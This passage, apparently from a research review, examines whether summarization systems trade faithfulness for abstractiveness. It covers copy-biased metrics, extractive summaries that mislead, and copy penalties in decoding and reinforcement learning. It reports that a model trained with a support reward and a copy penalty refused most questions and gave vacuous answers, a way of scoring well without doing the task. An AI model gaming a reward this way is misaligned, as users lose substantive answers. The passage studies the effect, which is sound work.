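| Multi-News: 800 words instead of 500 | +1.7 | +4.5 | about +2 |

The penalty only moves the CNN/DailyMail model along its own trade-off line. F@50 describes the model rather than a particular setting, so it cannot change, and the distance barely changes. The adjusted score still rises by 8 points. For Multi-News, giving the model more of the source made it more faithful, but it also copied more. The drop in MINT cancels most of the faithfulness gain in the adjusted score.

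To tell whether a new method does more than change the amount of copying, a developer should therefore measure its distance from a curve of faithfulness against abstractiveness, which Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness and recommend as a measure. Varying the decoding penalty can produce this curve from a single model, so that every point shares the same training data. However, the penalty forces a model away from its most probable words, so a model trained to paraphrase might lose less faithfulness at the same MINT score.

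F@50 is more useful for choosing between two models when the developer can adjust how much each one copies. The choice of 50% matters because the models' fitted lines have different slopes. On those lines, the CNN/DailyMail model leads the 800-word Multi-News model by 9 points at a MINT of 30% and by 20 points at 70%. A developer should compare models at the level of abstractiveness the product will use.

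The weighted average takes the least work of the three, since it needs only one set of rated summaries and no controls. It can rank finished outputs for someone who considers one point of faithfulness worth two of MINT, but it doesn't show whether a system has become better at paraphrasing.

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) reports MINT and adjusted FactCC scores for a method that trains a model to rank faithful summaries above unfaithful ones. Both scores rise, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the original definitions. The paper gives BART a MINT of 57.9% on CNN/DailyMail, where Dreyer and colleagues measured 16.8%. It also gives BART a FactCC score of 49.1%, from which the formula would produce an adjusted score of 52.0, but the paper lists 42.1.

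Other papers report faithfulness and abstractiveness separately. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) replaces a name in the source, such as "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", and tests whether the summary still follows the source. Among the existing methods it compares, filtering the training data gave the most faithful summaries by this test but also the least abstractive ones, so a reader has to decide which matters more. *SumREN* (2022), which summarizes what people said about events in the news, reports a system that is considerably more abstractive than its baselines and also scores slightly higher on FactCC, so it is better than them on these measures however a reader weighs the two.

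## Why copying is not the same as faithfulness

Ladhak et al. and Dreyer et al. paid people to judge the summaries behind their trade-off curves. Many other papers use automatic faithfulness metrics, several of which give higher scores to copied text even when it is no more faithful. Relying on these metrics, or wrongly assuming that a summary made entirely of copied sentences cannot mislead, can make the trade-off look steeper than it is.

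### Metrics that follow density

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density, the average length of the copied fragment to which a summary word belongs. They used the *SummEval* expert ratings of 16 systems. Across individual summaries, both metrics followed density more closely than they followed the experts:

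| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. But density, like any measure of copying, cannot be used to identify errors.

A good metric should correlate somewhat with density, because copied text is more often faithful. But if DAE were related to density only through faithfulness, and the ratings were accurate, DAE and density would correlate at about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14. Errors in the ratings would raise that figure, but only implausibly large errors would raise it to 0.76.

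The metrics do detect something besides copying. If density's correlation with the ratings is also 0.38, the partial correlation with the ratings, controlling for density, is about 0.15 for DAE and 0.18 for FactCC. So among summaries that copy the same amount, both metrics only weakly distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

Researchers often use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so Durmus and colleagues also counted how often each measure ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the experts. They then repeated the count for pairs in which both systems had an average rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

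| Measure | Correct, all pairs | Correct, abstractive and faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

Across all pairs, neither metric did better than density, and both did worse than chance among the systems that were abstractive and faithful. Durmus and colleagues attribute the drop to the small differences in density within this group, which would explain results near 50% but not below it. In about 60% of these pairs, the system with the higher density was the less faithful one, so a metric that follows density would often pick the wrong system. BERTSUM was a similar exception in the 2020 ratings.

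The second column is less certain than the first because it is based on fewer pairs of systems, and even all 16 systems form only 120 pairs. A density limit of 30 is also loose for "abstractive" systems, since a summary made of 25-word sentences copied whole from separate parts of the source would fall below it.

Metrics for dialogue have the same weakness. Durmus and colleagues tested two of them, USL-H and MNLI+Adv, on replies that were supposed to be based on a Wikipedia passage. Both metrics correlated more strongly with density (0.52 and 0.51) than with human judgments (0.30 and 0.37).

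### Training a metric to ignore density

The researchers then trained a new metric on FactCC's synthetic examples, using a design that makes it hard for the metric to rely on density. Its encoder, which starts from the pretrained language model Electra, turns the source and summary into a set of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the summary is faithful, and another component uses them to predict the summary's density.

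Normally, both predictors would adjust the encoder to make their own tasks easier. Here, the training program reverses the adjustment that comes from the density predictor:

encoder loss = faithfulness loss − λ × density loss

The encoder therefore learns to produce numbers that help the classifier but contain little information about density. The weight λ gradually rises from 0 to 1.

This adversarial training reduced the metric's correlation with density to 0.28. The new metric ranked 85.3% of all pairs correctly and 59.2% of pairs in the abstractive and faithful group. A version of FactCC built on Electra without the density predictor scored 77.9% and 27.7%, so the improvement did not come from Electra.

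A perfect metric would still correlate with density about as much as accurate human ratings do, so the remaining correlation of 0.28 is not necessarily a fault. However, 59.2% is only about 9 percentage points better than guessing, and Durmus and colleagues tested the rankings on a single dataset. The experiment shows that a metric can depend less on copying without becoming worse overall, but the new metric is still unreliable for measuring small differences between good systems.

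### How a biased metric changes the curve

Suppose two systems are both right 90% of the time, but one copies everything and the other rewords everything. A metric that rejects every error and accepts every correct copy, but accepts only 80% of correct paraphrases, would score them 90% and 72%. The 18-point gap would look like a trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness, although the two systems are equally faithful.

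Such bias cannot explain the whole trade-off, because curves based on human judgments also show it. *UniSumEval* (2024) also reports the trade-off in human scores, but only for open-source language models and for summarizers that are not large language models. The slope of a curve based on metric scores is still hard to interpret, because it combines the systems' errors with the metric's own.

Comparing each system with a control that copies as much removes some of the bias, because the bias should affect both scores similarly. However, the two must be matched on the kind of copying that affects the metric. Summaries with the same coverage can have very different densities, so a metric whose scores depend on density could still be biased toward one of them.

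A metric that correlates with copying is not always easy to exploit by training a system to copy more. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis, tested something close to this on long scientific summaries, using faithfulness metrics that also correlated with extractiveness. The training method shows a model good and bad summaries of the same source, and one version used extractive summaries as the good examples and abstractive ones as the bad examples. The faithfulness metrics improved by 0.131, close to the average of 0.133 for all versions. The thesis suggests that extractive summaries might work better as bad examples, because the model is already more likely to produce them.

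### Newer metrics

FactCC and DAE date from 2020 and 2021, and later metrics use larger models and more varied training data. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six:

- QuestEval is a question-answering metric, like FEQA and QAGS.
- SummaC-Conv combines entailment scores for pairs of source and summary sentences.
- UniEval treats evaluation as a series of yes-or-no questions.
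- AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks to score how well two texts agree.
- MiniCheck is a classifier trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims.
- ChatGPT-DA asks GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to score the summary directly.

They first trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features, including word overlap, the share of names found in the source, and the ratio of source length to summary length. They called a summary "easy" if this classifier was right and confident, and "hard" if it was wrong without being especially unsure. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse even on summaries of medium difficulty.

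This result is consistent with a dependence on overlap but does not prove it. The hard group contains cases where surface features predict the wrong label, and it probably also has a higher rate of incorrect human labels. Even a metric that ignored overlap would score lower on mislabeled cases.

In a second, more direct experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors and compared the effect of a person's minimal correction with that of adding an irrelevant sentence from the source and leaving the error in place. For every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, adding the sentence raised scores disproportionately, in many cases by as much as the correction or more. Some increase is reasonable. If one of three sentences is wrong, adding a correct one raises the supported share from 67% to 75%. But correcting the error would raise it to 100%, so the correction should raise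 scores much more.

Surface cues unrelated to copying also affect the metrics' scores. AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date. Adding a sentence stating that the summary "entails the information the document discusses" raised the score to 0.76. Controlling for density would not remove this kind of error.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied similar edits to human summaries of long documents. GPT-4o rewrote each summary with instructions to keep its meaning, and in a separate version it added an unrelated sentence from the source. The table shows average scores for 351 summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. BARTScore is the probability that a BART model assigns to the summary given the source, and SummaC-ZS is a simpler version of SummaC-Conv.

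| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms replaced | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The lower scores for paraphrases are the clearest sign of bias. AlignScore scores fell by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv scores by 0.12, although an automatic check found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences. MiniCheck and UniEval scores did not fall, so not all newer metrics have this problem. It also varies by subject. On science fiction stories and computer science papers, paraphrasing changed no metric's average by more than 0.04, and the largest change was an increase.

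Adding a source sentence raised the average score in 16 of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset, but this is weaker evidence of bias. The legal summaries have about four sentences each, so if AlignScore gave the added sentence a perfect score, averaging alone would raise the average score from 0.52 to 0.61, slightly more than the observed 0.58. Still, a system could raise its score this way without correcting any errors.

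MiniCheck and UniEval scores fell by about half when GPT-4o rewrote the legal summaries with negations meant to preserve the meaning. Those drops may be partly justified, because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one published example from the computer science set, a problem that "remains unsolved" became one that "remains solved". Mujahid and colleagues had no human faithfulness labels to separate such errors from harmless edits.

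### Language models as judges

In the tests by Ramprasad and Wallace, GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the six metrics. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits or the addition of copied sentences. Like the others, it did worse on hard summaries.

GPT-4o-mini's main weakness as a judge was that it sometimes used its own knowledge instead of the source. In one test, it scored two summaries of Wikipedia articles whose facts had been changed: one that matched the altered article and one that was true in the world but unsupported by the article. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. A judge like this will miss some hallucinations that happen to be true, an error that has little to do with copying.

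Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* that language-model judges can solve sensitivity to extractiveness, but they do not test the claim. They wanted to test their own relevance metric on the systems from Ladhak and colleagues' curve, but the data was not yet available.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) compares these judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. The comparison does not separate copied sentences from reworded ones, so it cannot show whether the judges' errors depend on overlap with the source.

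*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examines the overlap between machine summaries and human-written ones, rather than the source, in more than 94,000 judgments. Judges preferred machine summaries to human ones more strongly when the two had less wording in common. A machine summary can differ from the human one and still copy heavily from the article, so this result is weak evidence about whether judges prefer copying.

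A direct test would give the judges pairs of summaries that people had rated equally faithful but that copied different amounts of the source. Any consistent preference for the summary that copied more would be bias. Simple baselines can also show whether a benchmark is too easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six collections used to test hallucination detectors on tasks other than summarization. In four of them, the prompt contained the correct answer, so a basic text-similarity score achieved near-perfect results.

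### Copied sentences that mislead

A sentence's meaning can change when a summarizer removes the sentences around it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a CNN article about Mount Everest. The article begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit but leave thousands of pounds of trash. It continues, "That's why an experienced climbing group from the Indian army plans to trek up" and collect the trash.

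One extractive system copied an article's sentence about climbers failing and a later sentence that begins with "That's why", but left out the text about trash between them. The summary therefore suggests that the army is going because most climbers fail, when the article's reason is the trash. Coverage is still 100%, because every word comes from the article.

Another system extracted parts of sentences and placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". The article says the climbers died trying to climb the mountain.

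Zhang and colleagues checked 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, for five kinds of problem. These include problems with coreference, the link between a word such as "it" and the thing it refers to, and with discourse, the connections between statements.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or phrase refers to something different from what it refers to in the source | 63 (3.9%) |
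| Incomplete coreference | It is unclear what a pronoun or phrase refers to | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment creates a false connection | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the context it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | 79 (4.9%) |

At least one of these problems occurred in 484 summaries, or 30.3%. Two of four trained annotators labeled each summary separately and then resolved their differences on the first four problems. The last is more subjective, so a summary counted only if both annotators considered it misleading. They agreed on 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one had marked. One of these described a steak-eating contest between football players and wrestlers but left out the woman who beat them, so a reader might think the men had won.

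The 30.3% figure is based on a broader definition of unfaithfulness than most studies use. Zhang and colleagues count a summary as unsupported by the source only if it contains incorrect coreference or incorrect discourse. Between 3.9% and 5.1% of extractive summaries do, depending on how often the two errors occur together. They cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries on CNN/DailyMail were unsupported by the source. That finding should be compared with the 3.9% to 5.1% range rather than the 30.3%, because both measure lack of support, so extraction is still much safer by the narrower definition.

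The narrow count may be slightly too low. One extract says that "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets", but in the source article this is a claim from early news reports, and it covers only births in the United States. The article adds that the reports were wrong, because five girls were born in San Antonio in 1959. The extract is labelled "incomplete discourse", a category the paper treats as supported by the source, even though the article contradicts the extract.

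### Why standard metrics miss these errors

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether existing metrics could detect the problems. They counted the problem types in each summary and correlated this count with each metric, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher correlation means better detection.

| Metric | Correlation with number of problem types |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 |
| DAE | 0.05 |
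| FactCC | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 |
| ExtEval | 0.54 |

FactCC and DAE both check for errors within single sentences. In an extract, each sentence or fragment matches the source, so any error lies in how they fit together. FactCC is also trained to treat every source sentence as a faithful summary. DAE's average error was 0.00 both for a system whose summaries had 1.04 types of problem on average and for the best system, whose summaries had 0.05.

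BERTScore may do better because the numerical word representations it compares depend on the surrounding text. ExtEval, the researchers' own metric for extracts, checks whether pronouns refer to the same things in the summary as in the source, whether the summary introduces someone with a pronoun, whether linking words have lost their context, and whether the summary's sentiment differs from the source's.

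ExtEval's advantage may be smaller on other data, because its lists of pronouns and linking words include only ones that are common in the test set. On a separate set of ratings for four extractive systems, its correlation with human judgments of individual summaries was only 0.10.

### New wording that the source supports

The Everest summary could avoid its error by copying less:

Climbers have littered Everest so badly that an Indian army team plans to bring down at least four tonnes of rubbish.

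This hypothetical version shares no run of more than three words with the relevant passage, and it converts the article's 4,000 kilograms into tonnes. The article supports all of it, including the reason for the trip, which the copied version got wrong. Measures of copying would rate it highly abstractive, and a metric whose scores rise with density would probably score it lower than the misleading extract.

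Some detectors reject even much smaller changes. Ramprasad and Wallace reworded a statement that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on one day to say that the person did not realize it was on another. Such rewordings often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a similar problem in a detector for machine translation, which can flag "said" as a hallucination where the reference has "stated". The detector learned this from training data that labeled such synonyms as errors.

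### The extractive end of the curve

If copied sentences can mislead, a trade-off curve may not reach 100% faithfulness even when a system copies everything. Under the narrow definition, an average of about 95% to 96% of the summaries from the 16 extractive systems would have no unsupported connection. Under the broad definition, the figure is about 70%.

The average also hides large differences between systems with the same coverage. The simplest system, which copies the first three sentences of the article, averaged 0.05 problem types per summary. The worst averaged 1.04, but it selects sentence fragments to match the human reference as closely as possible, so it could not be used on a new article that has no reference. Among the 14 systems that need no reference, the average still ranged from 0.05 to 0.58. All of them would have 100% coverage, so the amount of copying cannot explain the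 difference.

Density would distinguish some of these systems. A summary made of three consecutive 20-word sentences has a density of 60, because the sentences form one copied fragment, while a summary made of three 20-word sentences from different parts of the article has a density of 20. The consecutive sentences are safer because they keep more of their original context. Density is therefore a better horizontal axis than coverage for extracts, although it cannot show whether a particular gap between copied sentences matters.

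Most of the curves in earlier sections would not reflect these errors. Ladhak and colleagues used one-sentence summaries, which cannot have a broken link between two summary sentences. Dreyer and colleagues had workers judge one sentence at a time. The estimate of 91% overall faithfulness for the pointer-generator's output on CNN/DailyMail was based on the assumption that every copied sentence was faithful. If extracts have about three sentences each, an error rate of 5% per summary is less than 2% per sentence, which would lower that estimate by about one point. The correction could be larger for longer extracts, which have more places where a link can break.

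When a summary is mostly copied, a small amount of rewording can make it more faithful. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that replaces a misleading pronoun or phrase with the first mention of the correct person or thing in the source. It repaired 16 of the 28 incorrect references they tried it on. Replacing "that's why" with the actual reason would make the Everest summary both more faithful and more abstractive.

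## Whether penalising copying causes hallucination

The reworded Everest summary was more accurate than the copied one, yet all four of Dreyer and colleagues' BART models became less faithful at every step toward less copying. One might conclude that any system discouraged from copying will hallucinate more. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. A penalty on copying moves probability from copied words to words the model ranked lower.
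2. The source supports those lower-ranked words less often.
3. Nothing else in the system's training corrects for this.

If all three are true, hallucination rises.

### When the premises hold

Beam search looks for the most probable summary, so a copying penalty applied while a trained model generates text will nearly always lead to a less probable summary if it changes the result. A penalty applied during training changes the model's ranking itself, so after enough training a paraphrase can become the most probable choice.

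It is an empirical question whether the source supports the lower-ranked words less often, since the next choice after "verdict" could be "decision" or an invented detail. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, provide some evidence from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages found by a search. They sampled answers from four models and separated copied sentences from "authored" ones, which the model mostly worded itself. An automatic checker found authored sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones. The ratio was even larger in an existing set of answers labelled by humans, where 12.2% of authored sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

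If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and authored sentences that the passages support, then:

supported share = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

With the human labels, s_c is 98.1% and s_a is 87.8%. If authored sentences stayed equally reliable, a penalty that cut the share of copied sentences from 70% to 20% would therefore lower the supported share from 95% to 90%. But the models wrote these authored sentences without any penalty. The ones a penalty forces them to write could be less reliable, because they replace text to which the model assigned a higher probability, or more reliable, if the copied text was easy to paraphrase.

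Training could also make the sentences a model writes itself more reliable. To cancel the loss in this example, it would have to cut their error rate from 12.2% to about 6%. A decoding penalty alone can't improve them this way, because it is applied after training has ended. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score on its own output, any improvement depends on what the score measures.

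### A reward for new phrases

Kryściński and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a summarizer more abstractive. The model samples a summary and also produces one by always choosing the most probable word. Training then makes the sampled summary more probable if it earns the higher reward, and less probable if it earns the lower one. The reward is:

reward = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × novelty

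Novelty here is the share of new three-word sequences, adjusted for length. The final system also uses a separate language model, trained only on reference summaries, to help it generate new wording. The table shows the effect of the novelty reward on CNN/DailyMail without this language model.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | New words | New three-word sequences | New four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
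| ROUGE only | 41.0 | 2.2% | 24.2% | 32.5% |
| ROUGE and novelty | 40.6 | 3.2% | 39.9% | 50.6% |

New three-word sequences rose by almost 16 points, but new words rose by only one point. Each new word can make at most three of these sequences novel, so the extra new words explain at most about 3 of the 16 points. The rest must come from new combinations of source words, which can result from deleting words or merging sentences. Merging often went wrong in the systems that Lebanoff and colleagues studied, so the novelty reward may have encouraged a risky operation while adding few new words.

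Kryściński and colleagues had five people rate 100 summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance to the article, but did not measure faithfulness. Their new system averaged 6.35 for readability, against 6.76 for the pointer-generator, and scored about the same for relevance.

One of the published examples contains an error that neither part of the reward would discourage. The article begins by saying that Boston prosecutors released a video of a shooting, but the system's summary says that Boston police released it. "Police" would score higher on ROUGE than the correct word, "prosecutors", because the reference summary, which starts with "boston police officer john moynihan", contains only the former.

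### A penalty while generating

In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) penalized copying in a pointer-generator network that was already trained. Earlier work by See and colleagues had found that p, the network's probability of generating a word instead of copying one, averaged 0.53 during training but only 0.17 when the network wrote summaries by itself. To reduce this difference, Weber and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a partial summary's score in beam search when its average p was below 0.4. The penalty's weight grew with each word, so the search ruled out fewer options at the start.

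On 500 validation articles, the average p rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, but that was enough to break up most of the long copied passages. On the test set, the share of 25-word sequences in the summaries that also occur in the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2, which Weber and colleagues attribute partly to shorter summaries (50 tokens instead of 60).

They did not measure faithfulness either, and one of the two examples they chose to illustrate the method's benefits contradicts its source. The article says that a judge ordered the release of photographs of detainees, but that "the photos wo n't be made public right away". The summary generated with the penalty says they "may have been made public right away". The summary generated without it consisted of copied sentences and did not contain this error.

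Weber and colleagues suspect that a high value of p interrupts a run of copying and lets the network's attention jump to another part of the article, which would help it combine information from several sentences. If they are right, the penalty reduces copying partly because the network merges sentences more often, and many of the resulting errors would use words from the article but relate them incorrectly.

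*Point-less* (2019) moves a similar idea into training, with additional loss terms that penalize a pointer-generator for copying.

### Choosing which words to learn from

Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization*, changed how much a model copied without penalising it for copying. They varied how many of the reference summary words it learned to predict were in the source and how many were not. A model trained only on words found in the source used almost no others, although nothing prevented it from doing so. Training on more words that were not in the source made the model more abstractive.

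This is the only one of the three early studies in which people rated faithfulness. They scored summaries of 200 Gigaword sentences from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, defined as how well each summary preserved the meaning of the original.

| Summary | Words found in the source | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, extractive version | 98.6% | 2.785 |
| Song and colleagues, abstractive version | 80.6% | 2.865 |
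| Pointer-generator | not reported | 2.678 |
| Human headline | not reported | 2.778 |

The share of words taken from the source was 18 points lower in the abstractive version, and raters considered it slightly more truthful. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The source reports that a panel of experts expects German economic growth to grind to a halt. The extractive summary, "german experts to grind to halt next year", uses only source words but wrongly says that the experts will grind to a halt. The abstractive summary, "experts say german growth will grind to a halt next year", is correct, and its only new word is "say".

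The difference of 0.08 could be due to chance. With five raters per summary, each average comes from at most 1,000 ratings. If individual ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of one point, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.045. The scores are all close together, so the raters may not have distinguished the systems well. Still, the result gives no sign that more abstraction made this model less truthful.

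It is also consistent with the results for decoding penalties. The abstractive version was trained on source words and new words in roughly the 2:1 ratio found in the references, so new wording was often its most probable output, and no penalty pushed it toward lower-ranked words. The extractive version had less training on the new words it sometimes needed to make a correct sentence.

### Recent copy penalties in reinforcement learning

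Recent work often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt. GRPO makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if below.

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, use GRPO to train a model to rewrite sentences in simpler language. The reward starts as the output's SARI score, scaled to between 0 and 1. SARI compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. The reward drops by 0.5, but not below zero, if the output is identical to the source and the human simplification is not. Changing a single word avoids this penalty, so it only weakly encourages paraphrasing. They evaluated the model only with SARI, which does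 not measure faithfulness, and did not train a version without the copy penalty.

Pham and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the checker marks as supported, then repeated the training with a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that require long answers. A sentence is "vacuous" if the checker marks it as supported when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the answers contain the expected facts.

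| Training | Supported | Copied words | Answer length | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Same reward with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Adding the copy penalty to the reward raised the share of unsupported sentences in the output from 1.1% to 8.0%. This was still below the original model's 12.9%, so training with the reward and penalty together reduced unsupported sentences as well as copying.

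The reduction is less useful than it looks, because the model refused almost two thirds of the questions and much of what it wrote was vacuous. If none of the vacuous sentences were unsupported, the error rate among the remaining sentences would have risen from about 16% in the original model to 25%. This is a rough estimate, since the published percentages do not show how the categories overlap.

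The results also show a possibility missing from the original argument. A model under pressure to copy less can make a vaguer claim, or no claim, instead of inventing one. A summarizer has less reason to refuse than a question-answering system, but it can still leave out details, and a faithfulness score would not detect the loss.

### Training toward copying

If discouraging copying causes hallucination, encouraging it might make a system more faithful. *BLooP* (2026) reports that this can work at decoding time, using a method that favors word pairs from the source. The evidence for encouraging copying during training is less clear.

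In Pham and colleagues' experiment, rewarding support nearly doubled the share of copied words and almost eliminated unsupported sentences. But the answers also became much shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward did not target copying directly, but copying was an easy way to earn it, much as Roit and colleagues' entailment reward had raised coverage.

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, ran a test that comes closer to rewarding copying itself. It is an earlier account of the experiment in the thesis on hospital summaries, where choosing extractive good examples and abstractive bad ones gave no extra improvement. They began with PRIMERA, a summarizer for long documents, and fine-tuned it separately on clinical notes, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. They then gave it further training with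 good and bad summaries of the same source:

1. The good examples were the reference summary and five paraphrases of it by GPT-3.
2. The bad examples were 60 damaged versions of the reference. In some, a language model had filled in missing phrases. In others, a program had swapped names, terms or numbers.
3. For each source, the researchers selected two good and two bad examples.
4. A contrastive loss made the model's internal representations of the good summaries more similar to each other and less similar to those of the bad ones.

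They compared nine ways of selecting the examples. One chose the good summaries with the highest density and the bad summaries with the lowest, so the more faithful examples were also the ones that copied more. The scores below are improvements, in standard deviations, in a combination of three automatic faithfulness metrics.

| Selection | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
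| Extractive good, abstractive bad | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Unlikely good, likely bad | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Average of all nine | 0.237 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.133 |

Adams and colleagues tentatively attribute the lack of extra improvement to how likely the model already was to write each example. Average results were best when training used bad summaries that the model was likely to write and good ones that it was unlikely to write, because these left the most to correct. The model already tended to copy, so extractive good examples taught it little.

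The experiment is also a weak test of training toward copying, because even the good summaries did not copy very much. For the chemistry papers, the average density was 3.5 for the references, 3.1 for the paraphrases and 9.7 for the fine-tuned model's own summaries. For the biomedical papers, the figures were 5.8, 4.0 and 12.9. The "extractive" examples therefore probably copied less than the model already did. The result shows that this way of choosing examples did not help, but not what would happen if a model learned to copy more.

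The selection that worked best also reduced errors in a small human evaluation. Chemists marked an average of 1.9 errors per abstract, compared with 3.2 before the contrastive training, but ranked the new abstracts as slightly less relevant. In the one example that Adams and colleagues discuss in detail, the abstract produced with this selection was much shorter than the others, so some of the reduction in errors may come from shorter abstracts.

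### A fixed model and a model that is still learning

Dreyer and colleagues' human ratings support the claim that, for BART, penalizing copying in an already trained model makes it less faithful, though the size of the loss varied between models. Because the model is no longer learning, the penalty can't improve its paraphrasing and can only change which words are selected from those it already gives some probability. The claim could still fail for a model whose alternatives to copying were just as accurate, or for one that copied so much that small edits repaired misleading extracts.

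The other claim is that penalizing copying must cause hallucination even when training also rewards faithfulness. The argument does not establish this, because such a reward is exactly the kind of correction that its third premise rules out. The copy penalty in Pham and colleagues' experiment shows that a faithfulness reward can be combined with it badly. Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, combines the two in a different way. It gives each sentence a credit:

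credit = (1 if not copied, otherwise 0) × (1 if not vacuous, otherwise 0) × support

Support is 0 if the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence is at or below a threshold, and rises to 1 as that probability approaches 1. A sentence receives credit only if it is supported and written in new words. Copied and unsupported sentences both receive none, so replacing a copied sentence with an invented or empty one does not improve the score.

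The method also compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question. Ordinary GRPO adjusts every sentence in an answer equally, so it is poor at separating good sentences from bad ones. Among the sentences whose probability it would change in the original models' answers, it would raise 75.5% of the supported authored ones, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

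Pham and colleagues tested the method with four models on five datasets. Compared with the original models, it lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. These figures come from automatic judges not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. Two language models compared whole answers and rated the trained models' answers about as good as the original models'. If these results hold up, a system can be trained without credit for copying and still make fewer errors in its own wording.

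The tasks were all question answering, but *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports a similar pattern for summaries. Its method trains a model to reject reference words that are probably unsupported, then penalizes such words during generation. As the researchers varied the penalty's strength, abstractiveness and faithfulness rose together, while Loss Truncation showed the usual trade-off. The summaries stayed at about 18 words, so the improvement did not come from shortening them. The faithfulness scores come from DAE, which tends to favor copied text, so its bias would more likely hide this pattern than create it.

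## Systems that are more faithful at the same level of copying

A method beats the trade-off if its summaries are more faithful than those of an untreated model that copies equally much. To show this convincingly, researchers need to meet four conditions:

1. The system scores above a suitable control, one with the same underlying model, the same training data and the same amount of copying.
2. The scores come from people, because several automatic metrics favor copied text.
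3. The difference is larger than sampling error.
4. The summaries are not shorter or emptier, since a system can also avoid errors by making fewer claims.

None of the following methods clearly meets all four, though a few come close.

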